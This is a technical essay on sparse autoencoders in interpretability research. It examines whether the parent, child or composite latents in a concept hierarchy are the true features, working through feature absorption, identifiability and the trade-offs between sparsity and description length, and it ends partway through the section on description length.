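# Which Level of a Concept Hierarchy Counts as the True Feature

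## Parents, children and composites in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. It appeals to researchers largely because they hope the parts are ones the model itself uses, so that a unit that activates on dogs, for example, corresponds to something the model uses to represent dogs.

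Some concepts are nested within others. Every dog is an animal, and the word "short" always starts with S. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give the general concept and the specific one a unit each, or it can fold the general concept into the specific unit and leave the general unit inactive when the specific one fires. Both versions can reconstruct the model's activity equally well. Researchers disagree about which version shows the true features, and some doubt that a hierarchy has a single true set.

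### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called activations. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied vectors from a one-layer model that have 512 entries, one for each neuron. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. One neuron in that model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

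A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of an activation vector, and a given vector can contain more or less of it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work from the hypothesis that networks represent properties of the input as directions. Part of the evidence comes from arithmetic on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector at or near "queen". If the hypothesis holds, an activation vector is a weighted sum of directions, one for each property, and each weight is how strongly that property is present. Elhage and colleagues caution that whether a representation is linear in this sense depends on what one takes the features to be, which matters a good deal for hierarchies.

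A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The stored concepts interfere with each other, so one active concept looks like faint activity in many others. This does little harm when each concept is rare, because rare concepts seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

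The concepts, if they are there, lie along directions that nobody knows in advance, and there may be far more concepts than neurons.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE looks for such directions in two steps. An encoder takes the activation vector x and computes a list of non-negative numbers f, most of which should be zero:

f = σ(Ex + e)

Here E is a matrix of weights, e is a vector of offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero (some versions also zero out small positive ones). A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from f:

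x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the model's activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the offset b plus a weighted sum of these columns, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. A *latent* is one entry of f together with its encoder weights and decoder direction. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguish latents from "features" because a latent is something the SAE has learned, which may or may not match anything in the model. The full set of decoder directions is the *dictionary*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons.

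Training minimises a sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises activity in f, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE may give up for a sparser description. S is often the L1 norm, the sum of the activation sizes, but researchers usually care about L0, the number of active latents. Some designs control L0 directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero.

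This formula doesn't refer to concepts or to what the model's later layers do with the activations. Because it omits those later effects, Bricken and colleagues use them as an independent check on the latents.

### One hierarchy, two dictionaries

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, define a hierarchy in which one feature is the *parent* of another, its *child*, if the parent is present whenever the child is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, so the same relation becomes set inclusion. For example, the set of dogs is contained in the set of animals.

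Implication is a weak test for parent-child relations between trained latents, because a latent that is active on nearly everything counts as the parent of nearly everything. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues on such grounds that overlap in activity is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that the field has no agreed list of requirements for a meaningful hierarchy.

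The standard example comes from Chanin and colleagues. Let p be the direction for "starts with S", and let c be the difference direction for "short", meaning everything the model represents about that word apart from its first letter. For simplicity, suppose p and c are perpendicular unit vectors and every other S-word contributes only p. The activation vector for "snake" is then p, the vector for "short" is p + c, and no input produces c alone. Two different dictionaries, each with two latents, fit these data without error.

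| Word | Activation vector | Dictionary A (directions p and c) | Dictionary B (directions p and p + c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | p | p active | p active |
| "short" | p + c | p and c active | only p + c active |

An ordinary encoder can produce either pattern. In dictionary A, one latent has encoder weights p and the other has c. In dictionary B, the parent latent's weights are p − c and the other latent's are still c. The parent latent in B has the value (p − c)·p = 1 on "snake". On "short" its value is (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, so it is inactive and the composite latent alone supplies the whole vector.

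The parent latent has the same decoder direction in dictionaries A and B and differs only in when it is active. The child latent is active on the same inputs in both, but in B it adds p as well as c. Someone who labels latents by the words that activate them most strongly would probably write "starts with S" and "short" for both dictionaries.

### Absorption, splitting and composition

Dictionary B shows what Chanin and colleagues named *absorption*. The parent latent does not activate on some children, and the children's latents include the parent's direction instead. Anyone using B's parent latent to detect S-words will miss "short" without any warning. Chanin and colleagues worry that a latent that appears to track bias or deceptive behaviour could have the same gap, and there a missed case is more serious than a spelling error.

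The parent latent may still activate weakly. If another latent had the direction 0.6p + c, the parent latent would supply the remaining 0.4 of p, so "short" would activate both. Grandien and colleagues therefore distinguish a continuous, soft form of absorption from the hard form.

*Splitting*, which was observed before absorption, occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent from a small SAE. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found that a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters) became separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Chanin and colleagues found a similar pair for the letter L, one latent for words with a capital and one for words without. They regard this as mostly harmless, since the two latents are easy to identify and together still cover the words that start with L. With absorption, a latent's label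 still looks right, but the latent misses some of the words it should cover. The boundary between splitting and absorption isn't sharp, because if every S-word had its own composite latent, the parent latent would have no words left to cover and the result would be splitting.

In *composition*, the merged concepts don't imply each other. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and need only one. As with p + c, the direction of the combined latent is the sum of two others. But blue and square also occur separately in the data, in blue circles and red squares, whereas "short" never occurs without its S.

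*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a different sense, for cases where "fruit" and its children "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one shared direction. In the running example, this would be a dictionary containing only p. It would rebuild "short" as if it were "snake" and lose c, whereas dictionary B loses nothing. "Parent-only coding" is a safer name for this collapse.

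### What counts as a feature

Whether dictionary B has made a mistake depends on what an SAE should find. The usual answer is "the model's features", but "feature" has no settled meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and said they did not have one they were confident in.

Elhage and colleagues considered letting any function of the input count as a feature. "Animal" and "dog" are then features, but so are "animal other than a dog" and "dog or Tuesday". Every latent in A and B counts as a feature, so the definition can't help us choose between them. Elhage and colleagues thought it too loose for a different reason, which was that "cat" and "car" look like features while cat plus car looks like a mixture of features. That intuition works for cats and cars but is much less help with dogs, because in a hierarchy the vector for "dog" is also a sum, of animal and whatever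 dogs add, and few people would call the concept "dog" a mixture.

A narrower definition admits only properties that people can understand. "Animal" and "dog" qualify easily, but English has no word for what a dog has beyond being an animal. This seems to favour the directions p and p + c, and so dictionary B. Yet B's parent latent is active on "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", which is hardly a concept that people use either. Elhage and colleagues objected that a network may rely on properties no human understands yet. They wanted the definition to allow for the possibility that AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, has discovered some chemical structure that is new to chemists.

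For their own paper, Elhage and colleagues mostly thought of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron. A large enough network plausibly has neurons for animals, dogs and poodles, so every level of the hierarchy qualifies. A and B differ only in whether the animal neuron stays on when the dog neuron is active, and the definition doesn't specify which happens. Elhage and colleagues called the definition slightly circular and advised against settling on any definition too early.

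Decomposability, which they want from representations in general and rank above linearity in importance, is more relevant here. In a decomposable representation, the meaning of one feature does not depend on the values of the others. Dictionary B does badly by this standard because when its parent latent is inactive, the word may or may not start with S, and one has to check the composite latent to find out.

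Four years later, researchers still had not agreed on what "feature" meant. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for causal standards in interpretability. They list four kinds of object that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, elements of an SAE's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. They attribute this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. For their own argument, they call any subspace of a representation a feature, and leave the question of whether it is meaningful to further evidence. By that definition, the plane spanned by p and c is a single feature, and p and p + c span the same plane.

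### The positions in dispute

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They were agnostic, but took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features exist in some sense beyond any one model.

Chanin and colleagues hold that the model has true features, that dictionary A shows them, and that absorption is a failure to find them. The failure is more serious because the reconstruction can stay perfect while it happens. They report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

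One can also argue that dictionary B is correct. Training rewards accurate descriptions that use little latent activity, and B describes "short" with one active latent where A needs two. Chanin and colleagues accept that B is sparser, and they prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a hierarchy like this one. The disagreement is over whether the sparsest accurate description of the activations also shows what the model represents.

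Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs can settle the matter. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones), and they argue that SAEs do not find such a set. They leave open whether one exists. They advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Similarly, someone who needs a reliable detector for S-words should want A, and someone who wants the shortest list of what is active on "short" might prefer B.

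Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that the level of detail must be chosen before evaluation, because a latent can stand for a single concept only relative to a set of concepts "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity". Whether p + c is one concept or two then has no answer until someone states how fine the explanation should be. They think the right set of concepts for a real language model could in principle be inferred, provided that the dictionary's size is close to the true number of concepts and that people can verify concepts at that level of detail. The first condition assumes that a true number exists, which is close to what is in dispute.

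## Why the same activations fit several dictionaries

Dictionaries A and B are two coordinate systems for the same plane. Let D be the matrix whose columns are A's directions, p and c, and let f be the list of activations on some word, so that the reconstruction is Df (the offset b plays no part here). For any invertible matrix M,

Df = (DM)(M⁻¹f)

so the dictionary DM, with activations M⁻¹f, rebuilds exactly the same vector. To get from A to B, M keeps p and replaces c with p + c. The activations (f₁, f₂) become (f₁ − f₂, f₂), because B's parent latent only has to supply whatever part of p the composite latent has not supplied already. "Snake" keeps the activations (1, 0), and "short" goes from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The reconstruction error is zero both times and can't help anyone choose.

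### A child that never appears alone

SAE activations can't be negative, which rules out many choices of M. A word whose vector was c alone would have the activations (0, 1) in A and (−1, 1) in B, so B could not represent it. Only such a word would exclude B, and the hierarchy prevents it from existing, because "short" always starts with S. Subtracting the vector for "snake" from the vector for "short" gives c whether the model treats c as a separate property or treats "short" as a unit.

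B isn't the only rival to A. Suppose the second latent has the direction c + tp, for some number t. Then "short" is

p + c = (1 − t)p + (c + tp)

and the only requirement is that 1 − t is not negative. Setting t = 0 gives A, t = 1 gives B, and t = 0.6 gives the soft absorption that Grandien and colleagues describe. Negative values work too. With t = −0.5 the parent latent has the value 1.5 on "short" and the other latent takes the surplus away again. So the data put an upper limit on t and no lower one. A sparsity penalty narrows the range, but that is a preference about descriptions which someone has to add.

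The data may not determine the parent's own vector. In the example, "snake" was represented by p alone, but a real S-word always has further content, and an animal is always some kind of animal. Suppose the data contain only dogs, p + c₁, and cats, p + c₂. We can add any vector v to p and subtract it from each difference without changing the data, since p + c₁ = (p + v) + (c₁ − v). Requiring the parent to be perpendicular to the differences does not always settle the choice. Suppose p is perpendicular to c₁ and c₂, which have equal length, and let v be (c₁ + c₂)/2. The new parent is then the midpoint between dogs and cats, and the new differences, (c₁ − c₂)/2 and its negative, are perpendicular to it as well. So "animal" could be what remains once everything specific to dogs and cats is removed, or it could be their average. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image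 Classification* (2026) lists two desirable conditions for identifying concepts in a hierarchy. Children should cluster around their parent while siblings stay apart, and each child's difference from its parent should be perpendicular to the parent. The original p and the midpoint both meet the perpendicularity condition, and the midpoint is closer to the children.

Two trained SAEs may differ as A and B do, with different directions in the same subspace. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that individual features can be unstable across independently trained SAEs while the subspaces they occupy recur. They conclude that SAE features are underdetermined as mechanisms, and advise researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

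Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* and question whether a network has "One True Decomposition" at all. They cite splitting as an example, since an SAE yields more or fewer units depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers have no principled basis for preferring one set. This is a defect only if one assumes that there is a single correct set. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues recommend treating decompositions the same way and choosing among them according to the aim, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

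That may well be right about levels of explanation in general, but the algebra supports it less than it seems to, because the algebra holds only if the parent has just one child and the two always have equal strength.

### Unequal strengths and many children

Suppose "short" has the vector ap + bc, where a and b vary independently from one context to the next. In B's terms this is

ap + bc = (a − b)p + b(p + c)

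which requires a to be at least b. If a = 1 and b = 3, B's parent latent would need the value −2. The best B can do is 2(p + c), which leaves a squared error of 2 on a vector whose squared length is 10. Dictionary A has no error at all. With enough inputs of this kind, an SAE pays for B in reconstruction, and the data do favour A.

How strongly they favour it depends on how weak the parent gets. If a never falls below half of b, then a latent with the direction c + 0.5p fits every input exactly. In general, t can be as large as the smallest ratio a/b in the data, so t is forced towards zero only if the child is strong and the parent nearly absent in some inputs. The definition of a hierarchy doesn't guarantee such inputs, because it requires the parent to be present whenever the child is but sets no minimum strength.

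Variation in the other direction removes B's sparsity advantage. When a is larger than b, B's parent latent must also be active to supply the difference, so B uses two latents, as many as A. One active latent is enough for B only when a and b are equal.

Siblings place a second limit on the argument. Let p, c₁ and c₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose B has the composites p + c₁ and p + c₂. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5, whereas composites with no shared component would have a cosine of 0. The shared parent is therefore detectable in B's decoder directions even when the parent latent does not fire on either child. Averaging many such composites gives a direction closer to p, because averaging shrinks the child components relative to p. The average of ten has a cosine of about 0.95 with p, and the average of a hundred about 0.995.

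This shows that absorption doesn't erase the parent from the dictionary, and that someone could recover it by decomposing the decoder directions. It is not evidence that the parent should have its own latent. Leask and colleagues' blue squares and blue circles share a direction in the same way, and one can read that as "blue is the feature" or as "these two composite features are similar". The overlap can also be faint. If the parent's part has strength a and the child's part has strength b, the cosine is a²/(a² + b²), which is only 0.1 when b is three times a.

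### What it means for a model to represent a hierarchy

Every dog is an animal because of what the words mean, whatever happens inside a language model. It is a separate claim that the model's vector for dogs contains its vector for animals, and another that later layers use the animal part when the text is about dogs. Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between the *content* of a representation, which is what it is about, and its *vehicle*, which is the internal state that carries the content. Dogs and animals are nested contents, but their vehicles may not be nested. Hu and colleagues also distinguish information that someone can decode from a network from information that the network's computation uses. Nested activity among latents is a further property, since it holds in A but not in B for identical activations.

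The best-known result on vehicles comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of a vector for the text so far (the context vector) with a fixed vector, the *unembedding*, for each token the model could produce next. A larger dot product makes the token more probable. They define a vector as representing "animal" if adding it to the context vector makes animal words more probable without changing anything else, including the odds of a mammal against a bird.

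This requirement has strong consequences. If "dog" had a larger dot product with the animal vector than "cat" does, a push towards animals would also be a push towards dogs. So every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector, and words for other things have zero, given a suitable choice of origin. Any difference between two animal words is then perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that, wherever such vectors exist for a parent w and a child z,

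ℓ_w ⊥ (ℓ_z − ℓ_w)

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular difference. In the running example, "animal" is p and "mammal" is p + c, and we now have a reason for c to be perpendicular to p.

Park and colleagues use "perpendicular" in a special sense. They measure angles after *whitening* the unembeddings, which means rescaling the space so that the token vectors spread equally in all directions.

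They tested the theory on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. After discarding concepts with fewer than 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, they had 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. For each concept, they estimated a vector from some of its words and projected the held-out words and random words onto it. On the scale they used, the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for all other words. For most noun concepts in Gemma, the held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembeddings among the words. Results for LLaMA were largely the same.

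*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that the right angles are less impressive than they seem. It reports much the same geometry when the original code is run on emotion words, on five categories of unrelated objects, and on random, untrained unembeddings. Whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular to one another, and if they were exactly perpendicular, the theorem would hold for any hierarchy. For example, if a category's tokens have perpendicular unit vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the category's vector is their average, then the difference between x₁ and that average is (2x₁ − x₂ − x₃)/3, and its dot product with the average is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. (The post uses the sum instead of the average, which gives a product of −2, but the argument works with the average.) Gemma-2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions,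 so the vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular, but random vectors in that many dimensions come close, with cosines typically about 0.02 away from zero.

This is a good objection to inferring a hierarchy from the right angles, but it applies much less to the test with held-out words. If token vectors were perpendicular, the average of some bleggs would have a dot product of zero with any blegg left out, so an invented category like this would fail the test. Real categories mostly passed, so animal words do share something in Gemma's output layer that the model learned in training.

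What the dictionaries have in common may simply reflect which words occur together. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. In their fit for a small tree of organisms, the excess of co-occurrence over chance falls to about 29% of its previous value with each step along the tree. They prove that in embeddings built from such statistics, the leading directions of variation separate large branches and later ones separate finer branches. They confirm this in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and find the same pattern in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry need not come from any mechanism in the model for handling hierarchies.

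Their analysis also gives another set of axes for the same vectors, none of which represents "animal" or "bird" on its own. The first axis is roughly constant across the hierarchy, and the second gives animals and plants opposite signs. The third separates birds from fish, and the fourth separates flowers from trees. In the idealised theory these two have equal variance, so any rotation of the pair is as good as the original.

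Do Park and colleagues' findings favour A or B, then? The vectors they attach to "animal" and "mammal" are p and p + c, which are B's decoder directions. But they also find that the animal vector has about the same dot product with every animal word, dogs included, and this is how A's parent latent behaves, while B's goes silent on dogs. Both facts are about activation vectors that A and B rebuild equally well, so they can't separate the two. If anything, the theory makes separation harder. When every animal is equally an animal, the parent's strength does not vary, and variation in strength was what could tell against B. (In practice Park and colleagues expect some scatter around the common value.)

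Park and colleagues also leave aside the internal layers, where researchers usually apply SAEs. These SAEs usually minimise ordinary squared error without whitening, so directions that are orthogonal in Park and colleagues' sense may not be orthogonal in the space where the SAE works. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies the question in intermediate layers and for multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under "baseball player".

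### What identifiability results promise

Another hope is that mathematics can guarantee the right answer. A set of hidden causes is *identifiable* if the data determine it completely, apart from harmless changes such as the order of the causes. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines two bodies of theory to argue that a neural network's features are identifiable in this sense.

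In one model, hidden variables z, such as "there is an elephant", generate the data, and a network turns the data into activations y. If the network is a classifier with a linear final layer and reaches the best possible training loss on data of a certain form, its activations are provably a linear function of the hidden variables, so y = Φz for some matrix Φ. Under the theory of compressed sensing, z can be recovered from y even though z has more entries, provided few variables are active at once. If at most K of N variables are active, y must have more than roughly K log(N/K) dimensions. With 100 active variables out of a million, that is about 920, up to a constant factor. Sparse coding should then recover the true variables, up to their order and scale.

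Replacing c with p + c is neither a reordering nor a rescaling, so if this guarantee held for a hierarchy, we could use it to choose between A and B.

Klindt and colleagues are open about their demanding assumptions. The theorem about classifiers requires a global optimum and as many dimensions as variables, whereas in superposition there are more variables than dimensions. Compressed sensing assumes that Φ is known. When it isn't, one must also learn the dictionary, and the search can get stuck in local optima. They also cite a proof that an SAE's simple encoder falls short of optimal recovery, and they concede that the idea of true variables behind the data is "somewhat controversial".

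A hierarchy causes a problem even if all of that is granted. In the running example, someone who already has dictionary A can work out the activations for "short" unambiguously, so the whole difficulty lies in learning the dictionary. Two accounts of the hidden variables produce identical data. In one, the variables are "starts with S" and "short", and "short" never occurs without the other. In the other, they are "S-word other than 'short'" and "short", and the two never occur together. Both are sparse. No theorem can establish which account is true from these data without an assumption that excludes one of them. Statistical independence, a common assumption in this literature, excludes both, since in each account one variable carries information about the other. Assuming that the variables' strengths vary independently would work better, for the reason already given.

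Nobody can check recovered variables against the truth in a real network, so Klindt and colleagues propose using human interpretability instead. They assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture, just as a unit for elephants is easier to interpret than a unit for elephants and balls. For A and B, this standard has the same problem as the definition that admits only properties people can understand. A's parent latent is easier to interpret than B's, but p + c is a more natural concept than c, even though p + c is the mixture.

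### Detecting a concept without isolating it

Part of the dispute comes from treating whether an SAE has learned a concept as a yes-or-no question. Zhang and colleagues, who define a concept as a set of inputs, distinguish three grades of success. In their definitions, either a single latent or a group of latents can stand for a concept, and a group counts as active only when all its members are. A group *detects* a concept if it is active on every example of it (apart from a set of probability zero). It *separates* the concept if it is also inactive on all other data. It *approximates* the concept if it does this over the entire activation space, including regions where no data lie, with a total error below a chosen bound.

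On these definitions A and B each have a gap.

| Concept | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| All S-words | Parent latent separates it | Nothing detects it |
| "short" | Child latent separates it | Composite latent separates it |
| S-words other than "short" | Parent latent detects it but does not separate it | Parent latent separates it |

Dictionary B can't detect S-words as a whole because it would need the rule "either latent is active", and a group in this framework means that both are active. Dictionary A can't detect S-words other than "short" because it would need "parent active and child inactive", which the framework doesn't allow either. So A looks better if the list of concepts to find includes "starts with S", and B looks better if it includes "S-words other than 'short'". Most people would choose the first list, but choosing it is a decision about which concepts matter.

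A's child latent, which has encoder weights c, and B's composite latent are both active when the input is c alone. This doesn't affect separation, because no word produces that vector, but it can count as an error under approximation. Whether it should depends on whether one cares how a latent responds to unfamiliar activations.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that geometry limits what adding latents can achieve. With a ReLU encoder, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a group of latents always covers a region without dents or holes. If the examples of a child concept surround other members of the parent, any group that covers the child also covers those members. For example, if a child occurs at p + c and p − c, and another member of the parent sits halfway between them at p, no ReLU SAE of any width can separate the child from that member. Zhang and colleagues therefore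 say that splitting is not a universal remedy in hierarchies.

Where a cluster can be separated from others, doing so may take several latents. In an experiment on two-dimensional clusters, the best single ReLU latent for a cluster surrounded by others scored 0.405 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect match. Seven latents together scored 0.887. Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on a separate set of partly overlapping clusters. The labels contained no parent-child relations, but the learned regions formed a hierarchy. Regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outward neighbours, against 70–73% the other way round. Nested activity among latents can evidently come from the shape of the encoder's regions, even when the concepts are not nested.

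Zhang and colleagues then looked at 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. They labelled words by their first letters, which makes the labels exactly nested (every word in "st" is also in "s"). For each label they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of its words. For single letters, the latent's active set roughly matched the label in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and the SAEs seemed to have learned something like "this letter is near the start". Of 58,104 nested pairs of labels, 0.8% stayed nested in the latents. In 39% the parent and child had the same latent, and in 29% the child's latent lay outside the parent's.

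In these SAEs, absorption was more often a partial overlap between two latents than a child latent taking over its parent's direction, which is how Chanin and colleagues describe absorption. Neither of the overlapping latents matched a level of the spelling hierarchy. In one SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 S-words, and a latent for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of them. That latent was also active on "estanding". Only 0.01% of absorbing latents had an active set that contained the parent's or lay inside it, and about half the tokens they responded to did not begin with the parent's letter.

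## What sparsity and description length prefer

Dictionaries A and B have the same reconstruction error, but an SAE's training loss also includes a sparsity penalty, which can differ between them. It is reasonable to care which has the lower penalty, since people generally prefer the shorter of two equally accurate explanations. But "shorter" has several meanings here, and they don't always favor the same dictionary.

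In the running example, suppose that 25% of words start with S and 5% of all words are the word "short". These frequencies are unrealistic for English, but Chanin and colleagues use them for a parent and child in their toy data. With these frequencies, 20% of words have the vector p, 5% have p + c, and the remaining 75% contain neither direction.

### The price of an extra latent

In dictionary A, the parent latent is active on 25% of words and the child latent on 5%, so the expected L0 is 0.30. In dictionary B, the parent latent is active on only 20% because it is inactive on "short", and the composite latent is active on 5%, so the expected L0 is 0.25.

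L1 depends on the lengths of the decoder directions. If those lengths were unconstrained, an SAE could halve its L1 by doubling every direction and halving every activation, without changing its reconstructions. A common remedy is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. The vector p + c has length √2, so a composite latent of unit length needs an activation of about 1.414 to reconstruct "short". B's expected L1 is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.414, or about 0.271, compared with 0.30 for A. B's L1 is still lower, but its saving shrinks from 17% to 10%.

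### Sliding from A to B

To prove that absorption lowers the loss, Chanin and colleagues move gradually from one dictionary to the other. As before, the second latent has the direction c + tp (they write δ for t), so t = 0 gives A and t = 1 gives B. The parent latent has encoder weights p − tc, the second latent has encoder weights c, and there are no offsets.

Every t from 0 to 1 rebuilds both words exactly. On "snake" only the parent latent is active, with the value 1. On "short" the parent latent has the value 1 − t and the other latent has the value 1. The expected sum of activations is

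0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − t) = 0.30 − 0.05t

which falls steadily as t rises. The slope is the child's frequency with a minus sign, so even a very rare child favours absorption, though only weakly.

This version of the proof slightly favors B because the direction c + tp gets longer as t grows, which is why the formula ends at 0.25 rather than 0.271. With unit-length directions, the activations on "short" add up to 1 − t + √(1 + t²). This total falls more and more slowly as t grows, from 2 at t = 0 to about 1.57 at t = 0.6 and about 1.41 at t = 1.

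By contrast, going halfway to B doesn't reduce L0, because "short" has two active latents for every t below 1. This difference matters once strengths vary. Suppose c always has strength 1 in "short", but p has a strength a that ranges from 0.6 to 1.4. Exact reconstruction then limits t to 0.6, the smallest ratio of parent to child. An L1 penalty favours raising t to that limit, which produces soft absorption, where the parent latent stays weakly active on most occurrences of "short".

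An L0 penalty may favor going further, switching the parent latent off completely and accepting some error. The composite latent alone can reconstruct ap + c with a squared error of (a − 1)²/2, which is at most 0.08 over this range. If the penalty per active latent is more than 0.08, hard absorption gives a lower total loss than exact coding on every occurrence of the word. Two SAEs could therefore show different degrees of absorption on identical activations solely because their penalties differ.

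Chanin and colleagues limit their conclusion to SAEs whose weights have this form. The proof gives the slope of the loss but doesn't establish where training ends up. It also doesn't depend on p and c being the true features, so someone who thinks the model represents "short" as a single unit, p + c, could accept the algebra and describe it as showing an SAE moving towards the true feature.

### The cheapest pair of directions

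According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), dictionary B is the best possible pair of directions for two nested features, with one direction on the parent and the other on the normalised sum of parent and child. The paper attributes the proof to MAIS, a research agenda on superposition maintained by the mathematician Lionel Levine. The result applies to *exact coding*, in which every input gets the best possible activations instead of the ones an encoder computes.

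For fixed strengths a short argument gives the same answer. If unit-length directions with non-negative activations f₁, f₂, … add up to a vector x, the triangle inequality requires

f₁ + f₂ + … ≥ ‖x‖

so no exact code can have an L1 below the length of the vector. B reaches this minimum on both words, with 1 on "snake" and √2 on "short". A needs 2 on "short". Allowing some reconstruction error doesn't help A, because the cheapest compromise for any vector is a slightly shortened copy of it, and a latent that points along the vector supplies exactly that.

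The argument doesn't depend on the hierarchy, and it proves more than a defender of B may want. Given enough latents, the sparsest dictionary has one for every distinct vector in the data, including one for blue squares and one for blue circles. Only a shortage of latents prevents this. Two concepts that occur independently produce three non-zero vectors (one concept, the other, and both), so a dictionary with two latents has to reuse them, and the sparsest exact choice is one direction per concept. A parent and its only child produce just two non-zero vectors, so two latents can represent one each, and the SAE doesn't have to split "short" into parts.

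Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses the general version as an open problem. When does every optimal dictionary recover the true directions, and when does it merge some of them, given how strongly features co-occur, how sparse they are and how much their directions overlap? A complete answer would still cover only optimal dictionaries, and Plascencia's trained SAEs did not reach the merged solution on planted features.

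### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose replacing sparsity with *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the activations. The sender transmits the SAE's latent activations, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the original vectors. The sender must also transmit the decoder, but only once, so with enough data the latent activations account for most of the bits. The best SAE is the one with the shortest message among those that meet a chosen error limit.

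A rough upper bound on the message for one token is

L0 × (bits per value + log₂ N)

where N is the number of latents and log₂ N is the cost of saying which one is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. At 7 bits per value it needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, the lowest possible, but identifying the active latent would take about 2,000 bits. (They give 13,993 for this case, apparently from multiplying by the 7 value bits where their formula adds them.) They concede that the comparison favours the SAE, which loses some information while the other two codes lose none. Still, it makes clear that the sparsest description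 can be a long one.

They also trained SAEs of various widths on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and compared the ones that had equal reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest learned latents that looked like whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE between these extremes, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The strokes are the most appealing of these units, but the SAEs worked directly on images, so there was no underlying model whose features could confirm the choice.

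Their toy model of splitting is more relevant to A and B. It has two concepts, such as "blue" and "square", that may or may not occur together. An SAE can give each concept a latent, or it can use three latents that are never active together: blue only, square only, and blue square. The three-latent version always has the lower L0, because a blue square needs one active latent instead of two. Sparsity alone therefore favours it even when the concepts are unrelated.

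Description length sets a limit. An on/off signal that is on for a fraction q of inputs costs on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

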